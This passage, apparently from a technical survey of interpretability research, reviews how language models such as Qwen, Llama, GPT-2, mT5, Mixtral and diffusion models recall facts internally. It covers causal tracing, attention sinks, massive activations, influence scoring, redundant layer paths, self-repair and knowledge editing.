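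| Model | Recovery lost, attention kept corrupted | Recovery lost, MLP kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, MLPs matter far more than attention in Qwen too. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underrates attention because information can bypass a disrupted attention layer.

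They therefore turned to a harsher intervention. They set to zero everything that attention, or the MLP, adds at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. They call this a knockout, although it removes a component's whole output rather than a single connection. To measure the damage, they adapted Geva and colleagues' attributes rate so that words close in meaning also count as matches. With $O$ for the subject's Wikipedia words and $T$ for the model's 50 top-ranked tokens:

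$$\text{objects rate} = \frac{|\{t \in T : \text{sim}(t, o) \ge 0.7 \text{ for some } o \in O\}|}{|T|} \times 100$$

The similarity scores come from Sentence-BERT, a model that turns text into vectors. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since "computer" and "laptop" count as a match at 0.71 while "movie" and "cinema" narrowly miss at 0.68.

| Models | Early component whose removal clearly lowered the objects rate |
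|---|---|
| Most GPT models | MLP |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | MLP |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Attention |
| Most Qwen2.5 models | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | MLP |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Attention and MLP |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Inconsistent |

The evidence from Choe and colleagues supports the claim that early attention contributes more in Qwen than in GPT models, but not their stronger conclusion that Qwen models recall facts mainly through early attention. The objects rate counts words related to the subject, whether or not the model still gives the right answer. Zeroing five layers of output also creates internal states that never occur in normal use. And the test that kept components corrupted measured the correct answer's probability, and its results favoured the MLPs in every family.

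Choe and colleagues tested whether early attention only combines the parts of a name, as when "Mennea" takes in "Pietro". They used 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token, so there was no earlier part to combine. The early attention effect remained in Qwen2.5 1.5B and its distillation. An attention head can also transform the vector at its own position, so it could add stored facts there.

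In the same test, the relation token just after a single-token subject became more important in all four models that Choe and colleagues tried, including GPT-2 XL. They suggest that one token leaves the model too little room to accumulate facts, so some of the processing moves to the next token. The last subject token may therefore be prominent partly because the usual prompts contain long names.

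No single design feature explains the differences between models. Llama and Qwen use the same type of attention, and Llama 3.1 8B relies on its MLPs even though they are about as wide as those of Qwen2.5 14B. The number of heads and the vocabulary size don't explain the differences either. A distilled model generally resembles the model it was built from, which suggests that the original training is at least part of the cause.

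### Multilingual models

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested recall in English and up to ten other languages. They used two decoder-only models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), and one encoder-decoder model, mT5-xl (3.7 billion). The encoder in mT5-xl processes the whole prompt, and every token can attend to every other. The decoder then generates the answer, using cross-attention to access the encoder's vectors.

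Causal tracing revealed the early MLP site at the last subject token in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM, even for English prompts. In mT5, the site extends over all the encoder's layers, and the first subject token matters almost as much as the last. This may be because every subject token in mT5's encoder can attend to the whole name, whereas in GPT models only the last one can.

At the last position, the late MLPs were about as important as attention in all three models, whereas attention dominates in GPT-2 XL. Fierro and colleagues also read out the top token from each component, as Geva and colleagues had done. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs often produced the answer when attention had not already done so, although attention still dominated for English. In mT5, the answer came mostly from cross-attention.

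Attention knockout only partly reproduced the GPT-2 XL results. In every model, subject information reached the last position mainly in the later layers, as in GPT-2 XL. Information from the other tokens, which arrived earlier in GPT-2 XL, mattered in both early and late layers in EuroLLM and mT5. In XGLM it mattered most in the early layers but remained important through the last layer.

A patching experiment showed the order more clearly. Fierro and colleagues copied the vector at the last position of one prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into the last position of another, such as "The language spoken in Germany is". When they patched at a suitable depth, the model output "Berlin". The copied vector therefore contained the request for a capital but not yet the answer "Paris", and the model applied that request to Germany. When they patched in later layers, the model output "Paris".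 The relation thus reaches the last position before the model extracts the answer, as Geva and colleagues had proposed for GPT models.

Patching from English prompts into prompts in other languages also showed that XGLM and EuroLLM add the output language after the relation, while mT5 adds both at about the same depth.

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found a similar sequence in Llama 3.2 3B with 2,862 facts in six languages. At layer 16 of 28, a word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at the last position in 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in the other languages. On average, the English answer ranked first around layer 21, even when the prompt was in Japanese. The Japanese answer replaced it only in the last layers.

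This account describes only the prompts that the model completed correctly, which were 21.3% of the total. In most of the failures, the correct English answer never ranked first. In the rest, it ranked first but the model failed to translate it. To address the translation failures, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues took a vector representing the difference between a translation task and a recall task and added it at the last position in layer 21. The share of correct English answers that the model converted into correct final answers rose from 40% to 68%. The intervention worked at the depth where the translation step had appeared in the lens readings, so the lens seems to be usable in the upper half of at least one Llama 3 model.

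### Mixture-of-experts models

In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces its single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether recall depends on particular experts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token and layer, and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

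They added noise to the subject, restored expert outputs at the last position only, and measured how much this recovered of the logit difference between the true answer and a false alternative. They used 128 facts per model to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on another 128.

| Restored at the last position | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| All selected experts in the chosen layer | 0.90 logits (layer 44 of 48) | 0.46 logits (layer 19 of 32) |
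| The chosen expert alone | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| The chosen expert minus the average of other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect. Its output from a different fact did not help (−0.03), so the expert contributes information about the fact in question. But restoring its output never made the true answer rank first. In Mixtral, the chosen expert helped less than other active experts did, although the pair of experts the router selected worked better than other pairs, by 0.30 logits on average.

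The results agree with the finding that MLPs at the last position support the answer in late layers. They do not show whether such models also have the early site at the last subject token, because Lu, Modarressi and colleagues did not test restoration at that position.

### Diffusion models

Masked diffusion models begin with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, and every position can attend to every other. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, June 2026) compares two such models with conventional ones of the same size, pairing LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B.

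Causal tracing showed the same two sites in all four models: early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, and late attention at the position of the answer. LLaDA is more informative than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and may have inherited the pattern. In LLaDA, earlier subject tokens can also attend to the whole name, so the restriction on attending to later tokens cannot be the only reason the last subject token matters. The peaks in LLaDA and Dream were weaker and more diffuse than in the conventional models, even for facts that both models of a pair predicted with similar confidence.

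The comparison is also relevant to Choe and colleagues' claim about Qwen. Park and Jo found that early attention also had an effect in Qwen2.5 7B and Dream, but they describe the early MLP site as primary in both.

Editing worked best at the last subject token in the diffusion models too. It was still strong at the first subject token and dropped sharply after the subject. Edits succeeded in both kinds of model when the new answer was a single token, but with longer answers they degraded much more in the diffusion models. Park and Jo attribute this to having optimised the edit only for a fully masked answer, whereas a model producing "Inter Miami" passes through a state in which one of the words is already in place. Including such states in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance.

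### Hybrid models

The Qwen3.5 family mixes ordinary attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, the running-state layers mentioned earlier. Researchers cannot block or boost individual connections in the Gated DeltaNet layers. They could still change weights in the ordinary attention layers, but information could then pass through the Gated DeltaNet layers instead.

Patching at a position works with any type of layer, and Jumle's patching results indicate that the attribute position plays the same role in Qwen3.5-2B. However, the method behind the claim about two or three attention weights applies only to part of a model like Qwen3.5-2B.

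### The sizes tested and the sizes in use

The table lists what each set of models had in common with the earlier results from GPT models. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Size | Method | Carried over | Different or untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6.9 | Logit lens, boosting | Attribute position, late layers, a few influential heads | Memory answer visible at the relation, weaker boosting |
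| Llama 3.1 | 8 | Logit lens, boosting, deletion | Attribute position | Little visible before layer 15, small effect of interventions |
| Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5, Mistral, Mixtral | 6–34 and 8x7 | Retrieval score, masking | A few heads copy from the prompt | No conflict with memory |
| GPT, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek distillations | 0.12–14 | Causal tracing, zeroing outputs | Early layers at the last subject token | Early attention matters more in Qwen |
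| EuroLLM | 9 | Causal tracing, knockout, patching | Early subject site, relation before answer | Late MLPs also produce the answer |
| XGLM | 7.5 | Causal tracing, knockout, patching | Relation before answer | No early subject site |
| mT5-xl | 3.7 | Causal tracing, knockout, patching | Subject site, relation before answer | First subject token nearly as important |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | Logit lens, added vectors | Relation before answer at the last position | English answer first, then translation |
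| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mixtral | 30 and 8x7 | Patching of experts | Late contribution at the last position | Subject position untested |
| LLaDA, Dream | 8 and 7 | Causal tracing, editing | Early subject site, best place to edit | Weaker peaks, long answers fail |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | Patching | Attribute position | Single connections partly impossible to change |

The largest models in use are much bigger. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Its total size is about 84 times that of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in which anyone in this line of work has repeated the boosting experiment, and about 20 times that of Yi-34B, the largest single-MLP model in the table. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish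 the sizes of their leading models, and outside researchers cannot run these experiments on them because the companies do not release the weights.

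## Whether influence is concentrated in a few tokens or spread out

Saying that a few tokens matter most can mean that they receive most of the attention, that removing them stops the model from answering correctly, or that altering them is enough to change the answer. Different experiments test these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. For example, boosting two attention weights changes about half of GPT-2 small's answers, which could suggest that a few tokens control the model in the third sense but may be weak evidence for the first two.

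### Attention, removal and alteration

A hypothetical example shows that each claim can hold without the other two. Suppose one attention head at the last position determines the answer, and the model is correct if the contributions from all tokens sum to more than zero. In the intact prompt, they sum to 1.

| Token | Attention weight | Contribution | Total after removing it | Total after altering it |
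|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comma | 0.05 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| "really" | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| All others | 0.10 | −2 | 3 | Not altered |

Removing a token here means setting its attention weight to zero after the softmax. The opening word gets most of the attention but contributes nothing, because its value vector is zero whatever the word is. Removing the comma would change the answer, although a semicolon in its place would contribute just as much. Removing "really" would not change the answer, but replacing it with "never", which would contribute −4, would reverse it.

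Similar cases occur in real models. Boosting GPT-2's two weights changes far more answers than deleting them does. Adding "not" to a false statement made Pythia-12B give the stated answer far less often, even though the original statement had no word in that position for the model to depend on.

### Attention sinks

In many models, the first tokens of a text receive very large attention weights even when they have little to do with the prediction. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called these tokens attention sinks. To let models process endless text with limited memory, they kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but predictions collapsed as soon as the first tokens were dropped.

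The table gives the results for Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Tokens the model could read | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| The first four and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The first four tokens receive a lot of attention. Removing them makes the model's predictions much worse, but replacing them with line breaks has little effect. The model needs something at the start of the text, and almost any token works. The damage from removal varies greatly between models. In a similar test, perplexity rose from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B but only from 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B.

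Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the excess weight has to go to irrelevant tokens. The first tokens are well suited to receive it because every later position can attend to them.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks are useful because they limit how much information mixes between positions. In a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the vectors at other positions much more without this token.

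One head in Gemma's first layer attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning token. The beginning token's value vector was the smallest of those plotted, so the head adds almost nothing by default. A large attention weight can therefore mean that a head is inactive.

Sinks complicate attention knockout because blocking one shifts its large weight to the other tokens. This probably explains why Geva and colleagues found a substantial loss when they blocked the first token of a prompt, whatever that token was. Such a loss is weak evidence that the word's content matters, and replacing the word while leaving the connection open is a better test.

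### Massive activations

Sinks often occur together with massive activations, which are a few extremely large numbers in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median 0.2. Massive activations appeared in only two dimensions of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they appear only at the first token.

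Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these large activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these activations being large, but they contain hardly any information about the particular prompt.

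Experiments that set internal values to zero can mislead, because zeroing removes both the information in a vector and any constant that later layers rely on. Replacing the vector with an average, or with one from a comparable prompt, keeps the constant and gives a better estimate of how much the information matters.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how massive activations produce sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

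1. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms its vector in the same way in every prompt.
2. This moves the vector towards a direction that one or two early MLPs amplify enormously. More than 98% of the words in the vocabulary trigger this when they come first.
3. The large numbers persist because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Late layers cancel them.
4. Before each attention block, normalisation divides the vector by its length, which the large numbers dominate. The result is almost the same for every first token.
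5. The key at this position is therefore nearly constant, and many heads learn queries that match it.

The fourth step also removes most of the information about which word it was. For example, if one number in a vector of 4,096 is 2,600 and the rest are about 0.2, normalisation changes the large number to 64 and the others to about 0.005. Without the large number, the others would have become about 1. This is consistent with the small difference that line breaks made in Llama 2 13B.

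Attention sinks do not require massive activations, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of attention sinks barely changed (44.7% compared with 46.0%). *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also reports a training change that suppresses massive activations but leaves the sinks in place.

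Researchers agree less on whether models need sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues nearly eliminated them by letting each head scale its output according to the current token, with little effect on perplexity. But *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing sinks completely always made performance worse, and attributes them to massive activations rather than to the softmax. Both findings could be right if a model that has learned to use sinks depends on them but a model with another way to switch heads off does not. The cause of sinks may also vary with the architecture. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

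Sinks may also affect causal tracing when a prompt begins with its subject, as "iPhone was developed by" does. Random noise could prevent the massive activation from forming, and the answer's probability would then fall partly because the sink is missing. Replacing the subject with a different one avoids most of this problem, since nearly any first word produces the activation.

### Why training favours one token per head

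A head could spread surplus attention over many tokens, so the softmax constraint alone doesn't explain why the attention goes to one or a few. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) argue in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* that training favours concentration, even when a spread-out solution would work equally well.

They analyse a simplified head whose output is a sum of value vectors weighted by a softmax. Let $a_i$ be the score of token $i$, $s_i$ its attention weight, and $u_i$ its usefulness, meaning how far its value vector points in the direction that reduces the loss. Under gradient descent in very small steps, these quantities change at the rates

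$$\dot u_i = \gamma c\, s_i, \qquad \dot a_i = \gamma\, s_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j s_j u_j\Big)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\gamma$ shrinks as the predictions improve. The first equation means that a token's value vector improves faster the more attention the token receives. The second means that a token's score rises if the token is more useful than the weighted average and falls if it is less useful.

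Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, and their usefulness is 1.0 and 0.8. The average is 0.9, so the first token's score rises and the second's falls. Once the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the first token's value vector improves 1.5 times as fast as the second's, which widens the gap. Varre and colleagues prove that with a standard classification loss, the weight of the initially most useful token approaches 1 and all the others approach 0.

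The proof depends on several conditions. With a squared-error loss, concentration stays partial because the error shrinks too quickly for attention to concentrate fully. Concentration did not occur in the paper's experiments when a sigmoid replaced the softmax, since a sigmoid weights each token without making tokens compete. The theory also treats the value vectors as independent parameters, whereas in a real transformer they share weight matrices. Still, when Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, attention was much more concentrated in the one that used softmax than in the one that used sigmoid.

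Varre and colleagues then tested whether concentrated attention makes a model depend on one token. They divided a vocabulary into four groups and trained small models to identify which group all the tokens in a sequence came from. Any single token is enough to identify the group, so a model could solve the task while attending equally to all of them. The researchers took two sequences from different groups, swapped the token that received the most attention in each, and counted how often the prediction changed to the group of the token swapped in.

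In a model with one layer and one head, swapping one token often reversed the prediction, even though all the other tokens still indicated the original label. The effect gradually disappeared with more heads and layers. Each head still concentrated on very few tokens, but these tokens differed between heads, so a single swap affected only some of the heads.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a sharp attention pattern in one of them is poor evidence that the model's answer depends on one token. The iPhone prompt differs from this task because "Google" appears only once. Several heads attend to it and no other token supplies the same information, so altering it can change the answer even in a model with many heads.

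### Comparing attention with measured influence

In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested how well attention weights predict which tokens influence an answer, using Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained either a list of records such as "river: M" and a question about one of them, or a Wikipedia paragraph and a question whose answer is one word in the paragraph.

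Jin and colleagues measured each token's influence by replacing only that token with a comparable one and recording how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They did this twice for each of 12 tokens per prompt, with a different random replacement each time. They then ranked the 12 tokens by average effect and compared this ranking with rankings calculated from attention weights alone.

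Two established methods combine all the routes through which a token could reach the last position. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow. RIFT instead scores a token by its single best route:

$$\text{RIFT} = \Big(\min_{\text{routes}} \sum_{l} \frac{1}{c_l}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad c_l(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar A^{l}_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\big)$$

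Here $\bar A^{l}_{ij}$ is the attention weight averaged over the heads in layer $l$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the route stays at the same position and 0 otherwise. Each step adds a resistance of $1/c_l$. Moving to another position adds 4 if the attention weight is 0.5 and 200 if it is 0.01, so a single step with a low attention weight gives the whole route a high resistance.

The table shows the average rank correlation with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

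| Task | RIFT | Attention rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Look up a record through another | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Give the first of two conflicting values | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Answer from a Wikipedia paragraph | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest, because earlier tokens have more routes to the last position. In a model with 28 layers, the token just before the last position has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Methods that combine all routes therefore tend to favour early tokens, whatever those tokens contain.

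RIFT's correlations are high given how noisy the measurements are. The effects of two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the dataset, and RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77–96% as well as the other replacement did. But a score calculated from attention only predicts influence, and confirming the prediction still requires an intervention.

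In these prompts, influence was concentrated. RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 words in 115 of the 128 Wikipedia prompts, and words unrelated to the question had small, noisy effects. The best route from the answer usually stayed at the answer's position until a middle or late layer, then went straight to the last position. This agrees with the patching results for stated answers, although Jin and colleagues did not test the route causally. They studied only answers that the model takes from the prompt, so their results don't show whether influence is equally concentrated when a model answers from memory.

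### Several ways to compute the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied recall from memory and found that the processing at the subject position is spread over several layers. They used two models, each with 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly with a single token.

Researchers first looked for the layer after which a prompt's subject, such as "Angela Merkel" in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", needs no further processing. They copied the subject's vectors from one layer into all higher layers and found the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German".

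Hochman and colleagues then searched for layers the model could do without. They ran it a second time with a different subject, Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". They passed Merkel's vectors through only some of the layers and supplied Gates's vectors to the layers in between. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. They skipped as many layers as possible at each step and called the result a minimal path. A second search allowed the path to end later in the network.

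| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the subject's vectors suffice | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the first path, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path, including the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |
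| Average layer at which the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

In about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one path also worked with the end of the other. Hochman and colleagues conclude that models do not store a fact in one particular layer. They caution that models may not use the second paths in normal operation, since the researchers found these paths only by intervening. Their search could also have missed other paths.

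This redundancy is between layers, not between tokens. When Hochman and colleagues ran the first path and then replaced the subject's vectors with those of the other subject in all later layers, the model lost the correct answer in more than 99% of cases. So the subject position can be necessary even if no single layer at that position is. They changed only the subject's vectors, so the experiment doesn't compare the subject with the relation.

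The results also help explain the weak logit lens signal in Llama 3.1 8B, which was almost absent before layer 15. On average, the subject's vectors contained enough information for the correct answer after about layer 5, before the lens could show it. The results don't settle whether Llama has specialised heads for conflicts between memory and context.

Redundancy affects removal and restoration in opposite ways. When two layers are the only sources of some information, either layer may be enough, or the model may need both. The table compares these two cases.

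| How the layers combine | Remove one from a clean run | Restore one in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No loss | Full recovery |
| Both are necessary | Complete loss | No recovery |

Removing one layer at a time would miss both layers if either is enough on its own, while restoring one at a time would miss both if the model needs them together. Causal tracing, which restores activations, can therefore find a layer that is sufficient but not necessary. Removing or restoring the two layers together as well as separately would distinguish the cases.

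### Self-repair

A model can also compensate for damage while it processes the prompt, which researchers call self-repair. If a component normally adds 3 to the answer's logit, and later components add 2 more than usual when it is missing, removing it lowers the logit by only 1.

Hochman and colleagues cite two early examples of compensation. Wang and others (2022) found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying names when the usual name movers fail. McGrath and others (2023) described similar compensation, which they called the "hydra effect". Heads that do a different job can also compensate. For example, L10H7 and L11H10 partly make up for missing name movers by suppressing less.

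Self-repair is another reason a component may matter even when removing it has little effect. A large effect can also mislead if the intervention has damaged something unrelated, such as an attention sink. To estimate a component's normal contribution, researchers can remove it while holding the later components' outputs at their original values. The difference between the effect of this removal and that of an ordinary one is the amount of compensation.

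### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the strength of a layer's causal tracing effect hardly predicts how well editing works there. If causal tracing found where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

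Hochman and colleagues offer a possible explanation: an edit can succeed at any layer the subject's vector must pass through before the model can extract the answer, whether or not that layer stores the fact. This is their interpretation of their paths, and they do not report editing experiments. Comparing edits in the layers on a path with edits in the layers it skips could test the explanation.

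Tracing and editing also measure different things, because tracing restores the original information in a damaged run, while editing adds new information to an intact one. An edit can work by overriding what the other layers contribute, much as boosting a minor connection can make it decisive.

The mismatch Hase and others found between tracing and editing concerns layers, and tracing may be a better guide to token positions. In Park and Jo's diffusion models, for example, tracing and editing both pointed to the last subject token. However, Liu and colleagues made successful edits at the last relation token, so editing can work at more than one position.
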